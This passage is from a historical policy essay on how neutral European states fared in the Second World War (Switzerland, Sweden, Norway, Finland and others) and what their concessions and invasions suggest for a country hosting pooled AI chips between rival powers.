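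This is a good reply, and it probably explains much of the safety that buffer states have enjoyed. But it means the host depends on the balance between its guests, which is what realists say about neutrality in general. If the stakes double, so that the gain is 300 units and the response would do 400 units of damage, the chance of a response has to exceed 52.5 percent. If the stakes keep rising in the same proportion, the required chance approaches 75 percent, and the 90 units the host contributes hardly matter.

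The reply also assumes that the rival could respond in time. The Melians relied on Spartan help that never came. A power that expected the seized chips to give it a quick and lasting advantage might discount any later punishment, which is an argument for keeping the chips in storage.

Rivalry can even hasten an attack. The defenders say that each great power would accept not having the chips as long as its rival did not have them either. Karsh, as Bollt summarises the argument, thinks the same rivalry endangers a state caught between rivals, because each has an incentive to take it before the other can. Which view is right depends on whether either power thinks it would lose by waiting. Both could leave the site alone if they could see that it was secure, but the host's promises would do little to calm them if each suspected the other of preparing to seize it.

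### Where neutrality should fail

If the sceptics are right, we should expect great powers to invade, coerce or win over neutrals that hold a decisive resource or lie next to one. We should expect them to leave other neutrals alone, even badly armed ones, and this is where the sceptics differ most clearly from the defenders. We should also expect a neutral to concede most to whichever belligerent dominates its region, and to concede less when that belligerent starts to lose.

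These predictions are harder to refute than they look. Germany badly needed Sweden's iron ore but never invaded Sweden. A realist can answer that Sweden made concessions instead, but a theory that counts both invasion and concessions as confirmation risks fitting any outcome. The best evidence against the sceptics would be a neutral state that refused to hand over something a great power badly wanted and went unpunished, even though that power could easily have punished it.

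## Which neutral states were invaded in the Second World War, and why

At the end of September 1939, 22 European states were neutral in a war that already involved Germany, Poland, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Only five of them stayed out of the war until it ended. Defenders of neutrality say those five had made the likely losses from an attack too high, while sceptics say they were lucky or favourably located.

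The table covers every independent European state that took no part in the fighting that September, except the five smallest (Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and the Vatican). It includes Italy, which was Germany's ally and called itself a non-belligerent, and Iceland, which was sovereign but shared a king with Denmark.

| State | Outcome | By whom and when | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
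| Finland | Attack; at war beside Germany from 1941 | Soviet Union, 30 November 1939 | Finnish refusal to give up a base and land near Leningrad |
| Denmark | Occupation within a day | Germany, 9 April 1940 | Airfields on the way to Norway |
| Norway | Conquest in two months | Germany, 9 April 1940 | Ore route, naval bases, fear of a British landing |
| Iceland | Occupation without fighting | Britain, 10 May 1940 | Fear that Germany would get there first |
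| Belgium, Luxembourg | Conquest | Germany, 10 May 1940 | Route into France |
| Netherlands | Conquest | Germany, 10 May 1940 | Flank of the attack on France, air bases facing Britain |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Occupation and annexation | Soviet Union, June 1940 | Control of the Baltic coast, which Germany had conceded in 1939 |
| Italy | Entry on Germany's side | Own decision, June 1940 | Hope of a share in a quick victory |
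| Greece | Attack, then conquest | Italy, October 1940; Germany, April 1941 | Italian ambition, then German fear of British bases |
| Hungary | Alliance with Germany | Own decision, November 1940 | Land regained with German help |
| Romania | Alliance with Germany | Own decision under pressure, November 1940 | Protection after losing land to three neighbours |
| Bulgaria | Alliance with Germany | Own decision under pressure, March 1941 | Promise of land |
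| Yugoslavia | Conquest | Germany and its allies, April 1941 | Coup against a government that had just sided with Germany |
| Turkey | Declaration of war on Germany | Own decision, February 1945 | Wish for a seat at the founding of the United Nations |
| Ireland | Stayed out | | Surrounding sea |
| Portugal | Stayed out | | Distance from the fronts, usefulness to both sides |
| Spain | Stayed out | | Exhaustion after civil war, and a price for joining that Hitler would not pay |
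| Sweden | Stayed out | | In dispute |
| Switzerland | Stayed out | | In dispute |

Five of the 22 states, or 23 percent, survived as neutrals. Twelve others were attacked or occupied while still neutral, and four joined Germany. Worley's *How coherent a group were the European neutrals* also counts five survivors, leaving out Turkey because it declared war at the very end, though only as a token gesture. Golson's VoxEU column includes Turkey and counts six, which would raise the share to 27 percent.

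These figures support only rough conclusions. Even if the 22 outcomes had been independent, they would be compatible with any underlying survival rate between about 8 and 45 percent. They were far from independent, because Germany attacked Denmark and Norway in one operation and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in another, and the Soviet Union took the three Baltic states together. Those three decisions and the separate first attacks on Finland, Iceland, Greece and Yugoslavia account for all 12 victims. Hitler or Stalin made five of the seven decisions, so the outcomes reflect the priorities of two dictators at least as much as anything the neutrals did.

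The neutral states that escaped invasion were not consistently stronger militarily than those that were invaded. Belgium had mobilised about 600,000 men and held 1937 guarantees from Britain, France and Germany, but it lay on Germany's route to France and was invaded. Ireland had hardly any army and was not invaded. Golson credits the safety of Ireland and Turkey to the water that made a direct invasion difficult.

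Britain violated neutrality as well. Iceland had no army and had done nothing to favour Germany, but British troops landed there a month after Denmark fell, despite the Icelandic government's protests. Britain and the Soviet Union invaded neutral Iran in August 1941 to secure its oil and open a supply route to the Soviet front. *Twixt War and Peace*, published by the military history society BMMHS, says they left only after the fighting ended. In both countries the occupiers mainly wanted to keep territory from a rival or use it themselves, and good behaviour by the neutral state would have made little difference.

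### Switzerland and Operation Tannenbaum

Germany had no plan to invade Switzerland until France fell. The Jura mountains made Switzerland a poor route around the French border fortifications, and an attack there would not have drawn the Allied armies into a trap, as the attack on Belgium did. *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940* (Farquet, 2022) finds that every German plan for the French campaign respected the Swiss border, going no further than troop movements near it to deceive the French. In August 1939 Hitler told a League of Nations official that Switzerland "covers my flank".

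Germany began planning an invasion of Switzerland on 25 June 1940, the day the armistice with France took effect. By 17 October, staff officers had drafted eight plans, which historians call Operation Tannenbaum, or "fir tree". Six of the plans involved 9 to 11.5 German divisions. One draft set the force at 21 divisions, which the army high command cut to 11. From August the planners also counted on an Italian attack from the south. They expected the Swiss to fight well, but knew that Swiss troops lacked experience and equipment. The German army stopped work on the plans in November.

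On 6 July, while German officers were drafting these plans, Switzerland cut the number of men in service from 450,000 to about 150,000. A week later General Guisan presented the government with his plan to defend only the Alps, in a redoubt called the *réduit national*. The redoubt was not ready that summer, and Farquet thinks a siege could have broken it. He sees it as a political gesture that pleased Germany by sending soldiers home while the government claimed to be strengthening Swiss defences.

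Halbrook's argument that the Swiss army deterred Germany fits this sequence badly, because the danger was probably greatest just as the Swiss sent two-thirds of their soldiers home. The banks are no better an explanation, since Farquet notes that Germany's central bank sold no gold in Switzerland between June and October 1940. Historians who stress the value of the Swiss franc often quote a remark by a German central banker, but he made it in November, when the German army was already shelving its plans. Trade concessions did not stop the planners either. They completed one new draft on 8 August, the day before a trade agreement was signed, and another on 12 August.

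German priorities explain more about why Switzerland was not invaded. Once France had surrendered, Switzerland offered Hitler little that he needed, and he wanted his troops for use against Britain and then the Soviet Union. Italy also held Germany back. Its leaders preferred a buffer state to a longer border with their stronger ally, and the two governments would have had to agree on how to divide Switzerland.

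The Swiss controlled railway tunnels through the Alps that both Axis powers wanted. Germany sent coal to Italy through Switzerland, and the volume in 1941 was more than three times that of 1939. In October 1940, Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official at the German foreign ministry, wrote to his minister that the Swiss could not seriously resist an attack but would probably blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels.

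This letter is some of the best evidence for the Swiss strategy of threatening to destroy what an invader wants. Weizsäcker dismissed the Swiss army but took the demolition threat seriously, although the Swiss did not finish preparing the demolitions until 1942. A country hosting pooled chips could take some encouragement from that. Still, this is one letter from a diplomat who had served in Bern, written when Hitler had other reasons to leave Switzerland alone.

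Other historians think the danger was greater. According to Swissinfo's *Fall of France saved Switzerland from Nazi invasion*, the German historian Stefan Schäfer argues that Hitler intended a surprise attack in early 1941. Schäfer thinks the French ceasefire saved Switzerland, because in a longer campaign Germany would have crossed the country to reach southern France and the Mediterranean. The Swiss historian Klaus Urner also believes that Hitler wanted to invade, but Farquet objects that Urner reads too much into a remark from 24 June. Schäfer and Farquet disagree about how close Germany came to attacking, but both think it did not attack mainly because of events outside Swiss control.

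### Why Germany needed Swedish ore

Sweden is the harder case for sceptics, because it had iron ore that Germany badly wanted. Fritz's *German-Swedish Economic Relations during World War II* gives two reasons why the ore mattered so much. It was rich in iron, so steelworks needed less labour, furnace capacity and coke to use it, which saved about 2 million tons of coal a year. Some grades were also low in phosphorus, which made them essential for high-quality steel and weapons, and Germany could get those grades only from Sweden.

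Swedish ore was much richer in iron than German ore. The Swedish ore that Germany imported in 1939 was about 62 percent iron, calculated from Fritz's figures and import tonnages from Panzerworld, a military history website. German ore mined in 1940 was only 29 percent iron.

| Year | Swedish ore imported by Germany (million tons) | Iron in that ore (million tons) | Iron in Germany's whole ore supply (million tons) | Swedish share of the iron |
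|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 10.0 | 6.2 | 15.1 | 41% |
| 1940 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 13.4 | 40% |
| 1941 | 9.3 | 5.0 | 18.7 | 27% |
| 1942 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 18.2 | 23% |
| 1943 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 27% |
| 1944 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 11.0 | 24% |

Sweden's share of Germany's iron ore fell after 1940 because Germany had captured other mines, mainly in France and Luxembourg, but none of those mines could supply low-phosphorus ore.

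Most of the ore came from Kiruna and Gällivare in the far north of Sweden. For much of the year, ships carried it from the Baltic port of Luleå. When ice closed Luleå, from about December to April, trains took the ore to the ice-free port of Narvik in Norway. Ships could sail south from there through the Leads, a passage between the Norwegian coast and its islands. Because the Leads lay in neutral waters, the British navy had no right to stop the ships.

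### Helping Finland by way of the mines

British officials may have overestimated how much Germany depended on Swedish iron ore. In late 1939 the Ministry of Economic Warfare told the cabinet that Germany could not fight actively for more than 12 months without it. Closing the Narvik route alone would deprive Germany of only about a million tons over the winter. To do serious damage, the Allies would have to reach the mines in neutral Sweden by crossing neutral Norway.

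The Soviet attack on Finland gave the Allies a pretext. In *Norway and the War*, a chapter of the British official history, Derry (1952) describes the plan that Allied leaders approved on 5 February 1940. Two or more brigades would go to the Finnish front. The main striking force would land at Narvik and follow the railway to Kiruna, Gällivare and Luleå, to hold the whole ore line before the Baltic thawed. Five more battalions would occupy the Norwegian ports of Trondheim, Bergen and Stavanger. Britain eventually expected to send about 100,000 men and France perhaps 50,000. Derry accepts that the Allies sincerely wanted to save Finland, but adds that they gave their other aims less publicity.

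The plan needed Norwegian and Swedish permission. Both countries sympathised with the Finns and wanted to help in any way that would not bring them into the war. But they had watched Britain and France do almost nothing for Poland, and did not want to be left in the same position. They rejected a Finnish request to let foreign troops through on 27 February, and a British and French request on 3 March.

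On 12 March the British cabinet decided to land troops at Narvik anyway and, in the planners' words, "test on the Norwegian beaches the firmness of the opposition". The troops had orders not to fight their way through. Finland made peace with the Soviet Union that night, and two days later the cabinet called off the expedition.

A new French government revived the idea within two weeks, this time without Finland. In Operation Wilfred, the British navy would lay mines in Norwegian waters to force the ore ships out to sea. The Allies expected Germany to respond by attacking Norway, or at least preparing to, and under Plan R 4 they would then occupy Narvik, Trondheim and Bergen and raid the airfield at Stavanger. They hoped Norway would welcome them by then. The force at Narvik was to grow to 18,000 men and continue to the Swedish ore mines if circumstances allowed. An argument between the British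 and French governments about laying mines in the Rhine delayed the operation by three days, to 8 April.

This episode offers some support for neutrality. Norway and Sweden refused entry to the Allies, the side they preferred, and this deterred an Allied invasion because commanders had ruled out forcing an entry against real resistance. British ministers also worried about how neutral countries, above all the United States, would view a breach. But the refusal did not prevent a smaller violation, as the British laid mines in Norwegian waters without permission.

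### Why Germany stopped wanting a neutral Norway

Hitler at first wanted Norway to stay neutral. Ziemke's *The German Decision To Invade Norway and Denmark* shows from captured German records that this preference was sincere and self-interested. A neutral Norway protected ships carrying iron ore to Germany and gave German vessels a way around the British blockade. Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, wanted Norwegian bases for his submarines and raised the idea in October 1939. His staff was unenthusiastic, partly because neutral waters would no longer protect German shipping after an invasion.

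Hitler changed his mind because he feared a British landing. In December Vidkun Quisling, who led a small Norwegian party modelled on the Nazis, told him that Britain would soon occupy the country. Hitler ordered a study of how to take Norway, but the plan became urgent only after an incident two months later. The German supply ship *Altmark* was taking about 300 captured British sailors to Germany through Norwegian waters. Norwegian naval officers suspected that it was carrying prisoners but let it continue. On 16 February the British destroyer *Cossack* followed it into a fjord. The British crew ignored protests from two Norwegian torpedo boats and freed the prisoners after a short fight.

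Britain concluded that Norway could not stop Germany from misusing its waters. Hitler, convinced that Norway could not keep the British out, then ordered his staff to speed up the invasion plans. His directive of 1 March aimed to forestall the British, protect Germany's ore supply and gain bases for attacks on Britain. The planners had just added Denmark because they wanted its northern airfields and did not trust diplomatic pressure to secure them.

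Germany invaded Norway partly because it had already prepared to. The peace in Finland took away the Allies' pretext for landing there, and on 26 March Raeder told Hitler that a British landing was no longer an acute danger. He advised invading anyway, because the preparations had brought all other naval operations to a standstill and the nights after mid-April would be too short to hide the fleet.

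By the time British ships laid their mines on the morning of 8 April, German warships carrying the first wave of 8,850 soldiers were already on their way. On 9 April the Germans landed at ports from Oslo to Narvik. Denmark surrendered at once. Norway fought on with Allied help until June. Ziemke found no evidence that Hitler knew about Wilfred or Plan R 4, and thinks Hitler would hardly have risked his fleet if he had known. Hitler was right about Allied intentions in general, but Germany did not invade in response to a landing that it knew was coming.

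Better preparation might have helped Norway. It had only 16,000 men under arms, and Germany planned to seize the mobilisation centres before the other 70,000 or so could join them. One fort in the Oslo fjord sank Germany's newest cruiser and gave the government time to escape. By the end of June the German navy had only one heavy cruiser, two light cruisers and four destroyers fit for action. These losses came too late to deter Germany, but they suggest that Norway could have inflicted heavier losses if it had mobilised in time.

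The invasion also disrupted the ore shipments it was supposed to protect. German planners had expected about 2.5 million tons of ore to pass through Narvik in 1940. After the fighting, the first shipment did not leave until January 1941, and about 600,000 tons followed that year. Walter Warlimont, a German general who later reviewed the decision, argued that Hitler could have waited because the Allies would have had to leave Norway once Germany attacked France. Warlimont had the benefit of hindsight, though some German officers held similar views at the time.

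Norway is therefore strong evidence for Karsh's point that rivalry can hasten an attack. Germany benefited from Norway's neutrality but invaded when it no longer trusted Norway to enforce that neutrality against Britain. A country hosting pooled chips would face the same problem. If it let one owner get away with a small breach, the other might act before something worse happened.

### Sweden after April 1940

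Germany invaded Norway, which shipped Swedish iron ore, but not Sweden, which mined it. Once Germany held Denmark and Norway, it controlled Sweden's access to the western seas, which had carried about 70 percent of Swedish foreign trade. Sweden had almost no coal of its own and now depended on German supplies. Fritz describes a Swedish "joy of delivery", meaning that firms and officials were eager to sell ore because it paid for imports they could not get elsewhere.

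In terms of the inequality in the previous section, Germany had little to gain from invading Sweden, because it was already getting the ore, and a good deal to lose if the Swedes wrecked the mines or the railway. The Swedish army may have added to the expected losses, but the trade alone is enough to explain why Germany did not attack. Sweden also made political concessions, such as letting German troops cross its territory.

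As Germany weakened, Sweden became less accommodating. Under Allied pressure, it cut the ore exports planned for 1944 from 10 million tons to 7 million. Germany protested but accepted the cut because Sweden promised to deliver the low-phosphorus grades in full. The Allies did not know about that promise, according to Fritz. Trade between Sweden and Germany collapsed in the autumn of 1944, and Germany imported about 4.5 million tons of Swedish ore that year.

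The secret promise matters for any agreement that inspectors check by counting, because Sweden could keep to a limit on total tonnage while protecting the part of the trade that Germany valued most. A host country could likewise report every chip accurately while giving one owner the newest chips or the best hours of use.

### Finland's two wars

Finland was the first of the 22 neutrals to be attacked. In October 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a naval base at Hanko, on the south coast, and an exchange of land that would move the border away from Leningrad. Finland refused, and Soviet forces attacked on 30 November. The Finns held out for more than three months. In the peace of March 1940 they gave up about a tenth of their territory and leased Hanko to the Soviet Union, but kept their government and army.

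Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had also declared themselves neutral, and they received similar Soviet demands for bases in the same autumn. They accepted, but the Soviet Union occupied all three in June 1940 and annexed them that summer. Their contrast with Finland is probably the war's best comparison between giving in to a great power and resisting it, because the same power made similar demands at about the same time. It supports the defenders' claim that an armed state can make an invader's losses too high for conquest to be worthwhile. The comparison is imperfect because Finland was much larger and easier to defend, and Stalin may have settled partly to avoid a clash with the Allied expedition then in preparation.

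Finland kept its independence by resisting, but it did not stay neutral. It let German troops in from the autumn of 1940, and in June 1941 it joined the German attack on the Soviet Union to recover the land it had lost. Finnish leaders called this a separate war, but Britain declared war on Finland in December.

The armistice of 19 September 1944 restored the 1940 border, and Finland also lost Petsamo, its Arctic port, along with the nearby nickel mines. It had to lease the Soviet Union a base at Porkkala, close to Helsinki, in place of the one at Hanko, and deliver goods worth 300 million dollars. It also had to expel or disarm the German troops in the north, which meant fighting its former partner. But Soviet troops did not occupy the country.

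### Which predictions held

The sceptics predicted more accurately which neutrals would be invaded. Great powers invaded neutrals that lay on a route they needed or that a rival might use, whether the neutrals had large armies, like Belgium, or none, like Iceland. They left Ireland alone although it was weak. The sceptics were also right that a neutral would concede less as the dominant power declined, as when Swedish ore exports shrank in 1944. Sweden is still their weakest case, because it kept its mines and gained from selling the ore, so its exports were not simply submission.

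The defenders were more accurate about what happened once a great power had taken an interest in a neutral state. Finland's army probably saved it from the fate of the Baltic states, and the Swiss tunnels gave at least one German official a reason for caution. Norway and Sweden also turned down the side they favoured, as the defenders would expect. But the claim that armed and useful neutrals avoid conquest fails for Belgium, and Norway's usefulness to Germany protected it only for the first seven months of the war.

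Documents could settle some of the remaining questions. Farquet notes that sources on Hitler's intentions toward Switzerland in late June 1940 are scarce. A German record from that November explaining why the army dropped Tannenbaum would show whether the tunnels mattered to anyone with authority to decide. For Sweden, the most useful evidence would be German estimates of what an invasion would cost and how long the mines would stand idle afterwards. For Finland, only records of what Stalin and his advisers said at the time could show how much the Finnish army influenced his decisions to settle in 1940 and 1944.

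## What Sweden and Switzerland conceded to stay out of the war

Sweden and Switzerland were still neutral when the war in Europe ended in May 1945, but each had broken neutrality law, mostly in Germany's favour. Their defenders say that a small country surrounded by one belligerent cannot safely be stricter. Their critics doubt that a policy of favouring the stronger side counts as neutrality. What the two countries conceded, and how much pressure it took, matters more to an owner of pooled chips than whether they deserve to be called neutral.

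Much of the evidence comes from official inquiries held half a century after the war. In 1996 the Swiss government appointed an Independent Commission of Experts under the historian Jean-François Bergier and gave it access to company archives. The commission published its final report, *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War*, in 2002. The senior US official Stuart Eizenstat coordinated two other studies. Slany's *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets* (1997) focuses most on Switzerland, and the State Department's *U.S. and Allied Wartime and Postwar Relations and Negotiations* (1998) covers Sweden and four other countries.

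### German trains through Sweden

After conquering Norway in 1940, Germany wanted to use Swedish railways to reach its troops there, and Sweden agreed that summer. German soldiers going on leave crossed the country in sealed carriages, and military supplies also went by rail. *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Sweden*, a chapter of the 1998 study, gives an American estimate of 250,000 journeys in each direction and 250,000 tons of equipment. The estimate dates from November 1942, nine months before the traffic ended, and later counts are several times higher.

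Neutrality law did not allow Sweden to let German soldiers on leave cross its territory, even after the fighting in Norway had stopped, because the Hague ban on troop crossings makes no exception for either circumstance.

Germany asked for much more on 22 June 1941, the day it attacked the Soviet Union. It wanted to send a fully equipped division of roughly 15,000 men, under General Erwin Engelbrecht, through Sweden from Norway to Finland. Many members of the Social Democratic Party, the largest in Sweden's coalition government, wanted to refuse. The prime minister, Per Albin Hansson, told them that King Gustaf V might abdicate if they did, though historians disagree about whether the king had threatened to. The government gave way within days, calling the transit a one-time exception, and the trains ran into July. This was Sweden's plainest breach of neutrality law, because it helped a combat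 unit reach a front.

Sweden also let German supply ships sail through its territorial waters and sent its navy to escort them. International law lets ships pass through neutral waters, so only the escorts were legally doubtful.

Allied oil and German defeats eventually changed Swedish policy. In the autumn of 1942 Erik Boheman, the top official at Sweden's foreign ministry, went to London and Washington to ask for oil and rubber. President Roosevelt released 30,000 tons of oil at once and set the same amount for each quarter, but he wanted Sweden to send less iron ore to Germany and allow less German military traffic through its territory. In January 1943 the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, told the Swedes that Washington would no longer accept their claim that they had no choice.

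Sweden announced the end of German transit in August 1943, after the German defeat at Stalingrad and the fall of Mussolini. It confirmed the decision in an agreement with Britain and the United States in September. According to the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*, Sweden promised to stop the transit and the naval escorts and to send Germany less iron ore and fewer ball bearings, in return for more oil and rubber.

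Sweden may not have fully enforced its transit ban, even at the start. In a message home on 16 August, which American codebreakers read, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin reported that German soldiers on leave could still cross Sweden. He added that the Swedes would "wink at" army clothing, food and certain munitions that had been travelling as ordinary commercial freight. He was passing on what the German foreign ministry had told him, so he may have overstated it. But the Allies had no inspectors on the trains, so the arrangement would have been easy to hide from them.

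### Ball bearings

Aircraft and tanks need many ball bearings, which let shafts turn with little friction. Germany used about 100 million a year and made nearly 90 percent of them itself. The town of Schweinfurt, where a subsidiary of the Swedish company SKF had its works, produced 60 percent of the German-made bearings. SKF in Sweden supplied up to 70 percent of Germany's bearing imports, so direct Swedish deliveries met at most about 7 or 8 percent of German demand.

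Britain wanted Swedish bearings too. In exchange for the 1942 oil, Roosevelt asked Sweden to release two Norwegian ships from its ports so they could carry bearings and the machines for making them to Britain. Sweden held the ships for nearly a year because it feared Germany would stop letting Swedish ships out of the Baltic.

American planners thought that a shortage of bearings might cripple German industry. Bombers attacked Schweinfurt in August and October 1943. Dozens of aircraft were lost, and over the whole campaign German bearing production fell by at least a quarter. German firms then dispersed their factories and found that many machines could run with fewer bearings. The September agreement with Sweden also restricted bearings but not the high-grade steel used to make them. Sweden, largely through an SKF subsidiary, appears to have agreed to supply Germany with 30,000 tons of that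 steel, which made up for most of the bearings it no longer sent. A chip agreement could have the same gap if it limited finished chips but not their components.

In April 1944 the United States tried buying the bearings itself. A government corporation agreed to pay SKF $5 million for part of its output from June to October, only to keep it from Germany. *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Sweden* also reproduces Hull's May letter to the American military chiefs. Hull wrote that the Swedes doubted their bearings mattered as much as the Allies claimed, and suspected that the real aim was to drag them into a war with Germany. Bearing exports to Germany stopped in October, and in November Sweden agreed to end all exports there.

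SKF was a private company and could choose its customers, but the Hague rule of equal treatment required the Swedish government to treat both sides alike. Cutting off only Germany seems to conflict with that rule, so Sweden's later favours to the Allies raise some of the same legal doubts as its earlier favours to Germany.

### Swiss credit and Swiss weapons

Switzerland's largest direct favour to Germany was a loan. The two countries settled their trade through a clearing account in Switzerland. Swiss importers paid francs into it, and Swiss exporters to Germany drew their payment from it, so little money had to cross the border. When Germany wanted to buy more than the account could cover, the Swiss government guaranteed the exporters' payment and let Germany owe the difference.

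Switzerland granted Germany a credit of 150 million francs under the trade agreement of 9 August 1940, signed about six weeks after the French armistice took effect. In 1941, when German power was at its height, Switzerland agreed to a credit of 850 million. The total reached 1.121 billion francs, and the German and Italian armies used the credits to buy weapons in Switzerland. The Bergier Commission concluded that these loans violated neutrality law, which forbids a neutral state to lend a belligerent money for its war.

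Early in the war, Swiss arms makers supplied the Allies. In May 1940 a German negotiator, Karl Ritter, complained that Switzerland was an arms factory working "almost exclusively for the benefit of England and France". Within months, Swiss companies were making arms mainly for Germany.

| Year | Swiss arms, ammunition and fuses sold to Germany (million francs) | Sold to Britain and France (million francs) | Coal carried through Switzerland to Italy (million tons) |
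|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 34.6 | 61.2 | 4.8 |
| 1941 | 153.8 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| 1942 | 174.4 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 1943 | 200.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 1944 | 43.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Germany controlled France for most of this period, so even the small sales of 1942 can hardly be counted as sales to the Allies. Swissinfo reported in 2002 that 84 percent of Swiss munitions exports between 1940 and 1944 went to Axis countries.

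The Swiss arms firms broke no neutrality law, but the commission found several breaches by the state. In the winter of 1939–40 the government encouraged arms sales to Finland, which the Swiss public admired, and barred them to the Soviet Union. Between June and August 1940 the authorities banned arms deliveries to Britain while allowing them to Germany. That summer the head of military procurement urged Oerlikon, the main exporter, to send Germany as much as it could as fast as possible. Federal factories also supplied Oerlikon with gunpowder and cartridge cases, which made the state itself an arms supplier.

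Hans von Steiger ran the Swiss office that issued export permits throughout the war, despite a serious conflict of interest. He was also the only director entitled to sign for Machap, an arms company that Britain had blacklisted. The Swiss military department did nothing about the conflict.

The commission estimated that Swiss arms deliveries made up about 1 percent of Germany's finished armaments, but more than 10 percent of its time fuses. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, said during the war that every franc's worth of Swiss war material prolonged the fighting. Eizenstat repeated the charge in 1997, but the commission found no evidence for it.

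### Gold for francs

Swiss francs were probably more valuable to Germany than Swiss guns. Few foreign sellers wanted German marks, and after the United States froze German funds in the summer of 1941, the franc was the only major currency that Germany could still spend freely in Europe. Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, sold gold to the Swiss National Bank for francs, which Germany then used to buy goods such as Portuguese tungsten and Romanian oil. Portugal's central bank could exchange the francs for gold in Bern, so German gold ended up in Lisbon without Portugal buying it from Germany.

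The Swiss National Bank bought 1,231 million francs' worth of gold from the Reichsbank, and Swiss commercial banks bought another 101 million francs' worth. Nearly four-fifths of the gold the Reichsbank sent abroad went through Switzerland.

A large part of the gold that Germany sent to Switzerland was stolen. When the war began, the Reichsbank held gold worth roughly 1,100 million francs, including the reserves it had taken from Austria and Czechoslovakia, but it sent Switzerland between 1,600 and 1,700 million francs' worth. Germany bought some gold from the Soviet Union during the war, but it took far more, worth about 1,580 million francs, from the central banks of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The shipments to Switzerland also contained about 120 kilograms of gold that the SS had taken from Holocaust victims.

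According to the commission, the National Bank's directors knew by 1941 that Germany held looted gold. In the summer of 1943, after the Allies had warned them publicly and the head of the French central bank had told them about the Belgian reserves, they debated whether to stop buying gold from Germany. Gottlieb Bachmann, who chaired the bank's supervisory council, said that Sweden and the Netherlands had refused to buy gold in the First World War on the technical ground that doing so would create too much money. The Swiss could have used the same excuse. Ernst Weber, the head of the bank, replied that a country with a gold-backed currency had to accept gold, and the bank kept buying until the last weeks of the war.

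Neutrality law neither required nor forbade these purchases. The looting itself was illegal, because the laws of war protect private property in occupied countries and many central banks, including Belgium's, were privately owned. After the war the directors said they had bought the gold to protect Switzerland from invasion. There is some evidence for this. In November 1940 Weber forwarded to the government a letter reporting a Reichsbank official's view that the free franc was a reason to leave Switzerland alone, though his covering note did not mention that argument. The commission accepts that the purchases may have made Switzerland safer, but doubts that this was why the bank made them.

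Some Swiss economists and historians argue instead that the bank was trying to keep prices stable. The commission answers that when a central bank buys gold, it adds to the money supply, which tends to push prices up. Swissinfo's *Coming to terms with a tarnished wartime record* described the commission's findings as still hotly disputed ten years after publication.

### Coal through the Alps

Before the war Italy got most of its coal by sea. The British blockade forced the trade onto the railways, and by 1941 about half of Italy's imported coal came through Switzerland. On some days 30 trains went through the Gotthard tunnel. The transit was legal because neutrality law lets private goods cross neutral territory and an older treaty gave Germany and Italy rights to use the line.

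The Swiss broke the law by failing to check what the trains were carrying. About 1,200 wagons crossed the country each day, and customs officers glanced into coal wagons from above or read the papers attached to sealed ones. They searched systematically only once, in July 1941 after a British complaint, and found nothing. Officials said that searching every wagon would have stopped traffic, but the commission argues that irregular spot checks would have been enough. Inspectors in a hall with tens of thousands of chips would also have to rely on irregular spot checks.

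Switzerland conceded less than Sweden on troop transit, but it faced less pressure, because Germany had other routes to Italy and never formally asked to send soldiers through. The Swiss did carry more than 180,000 Italian workers to Germany between 1941 and 1943, and stopped soon after Mussolini fell.

When German forces began stripping Italian factories in the autumn of 1943, Swiss officials recognised that the northbound freight crossing Switzerland was plunder. They turned back used goods but let new ones through, a crude rule that reduced the traffic by about a fifth that winter. They imposed further limits in March 1944, but coal kept moving south until early 1945.

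### What the Allies charged for it

The Allies also pressed Switzerland. On 14 June 1941 the United States froze the assets of continental European countries, including Switzerland. This locked up almost two-thirds of the Swiss National Bank's gold, which the bank had moved across the Atlantic for safety. The freeze also worked against the Allies, because it made gold from Germany a convenient way for the bank to rebuild its reserves in Switzerland.

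The Allies also blacklisted firms that traded with the Axis. In the autumn of 1943 they listed Gebrüder Sulzer, a large engineering company in Winterthur that would not sign a promise to end its deliveries to the Axis. The Swiss government had forbidden firms to accept such foreign control, so Britain and the United States could blacklist a company for following Swiss policy. The operator of a chip site could likewise be penalized by an owner for obeying the host's law if that law conflicted with the owner's export controls.

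Switzerland banned arms exports to both sides from 1 October 1944, which met the legal duty of equal treatment even though Germany had been by far the larger customer. In February 1945 it froze German assets, and in March it promised an Allied delegation led by the American official Laughlin Currie that it would stop buying German gold, with small exceptions. A month later the Swiss National Bank agreed separately with the Reichsbank to accept much larger deliveries.

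Under the Washington Agreement of May 1946, Switzerland paid 250 million francs, half of it from the National Bank, and agreed to liquidate German assets in the country. In return, the Allies agreed to give up their claims over the gold, release Swiss assets and lift the blacklists. The payment was about a fifth of what the National Bank had spent on gold from Germany. The Allies had based the amount mainly on the Belgian reserves, and the Dutch government found out too late that some of its own gold had also gone to Bern.

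### Following the winner, about a year late

Hull thought that Sweden had made concessions to each side "in accordance with fluctuations of the war". The record mostly supports this, for Switzerland as well as Sweden. Both countries made their largest concessions to Germany between the fall of France and the end of 1942, then turned toward the Allies in 1943 and 1944. By late 1944 Sweden was releasing several hundred interned Allied airmen and letting American transport planes fly in. The Allies also considered asking for more as they began to win. In October 1943 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed that they ask Sweden for air bases, but the United States declined to support him, largely because the bases would divert resources.

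But the adjustment was slow. Swiss arms sales to Germany peaked in 1943, after Stalingrad, partly because Oerlikon was still filling contracts it had won by that January. Gold purchases did not fall much until the spring of 1944. A government can change its sympathies quickly, but its firms still have orders to fill and its banks are slow to change their practices, so a chip owner hoping that a host country will shift back toward its side may have to wait.

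### How well the excuses hold up

The concessions are easiest to defend in the summer of 1940, when Axis forces and Vichy France surrounded Switzerland and Germany controlled Sweden's access to the oceans. Both countries needed German coal, and a complete break in trade would have meant cold homes and closed factories. Under the August agreement, Germany was to supply Switzerland with 870,000 tons of coal. Even if the Swiss had kept all the electricity they sold to Germany, it would have replaced only about 8 percent of German coal deliveries.

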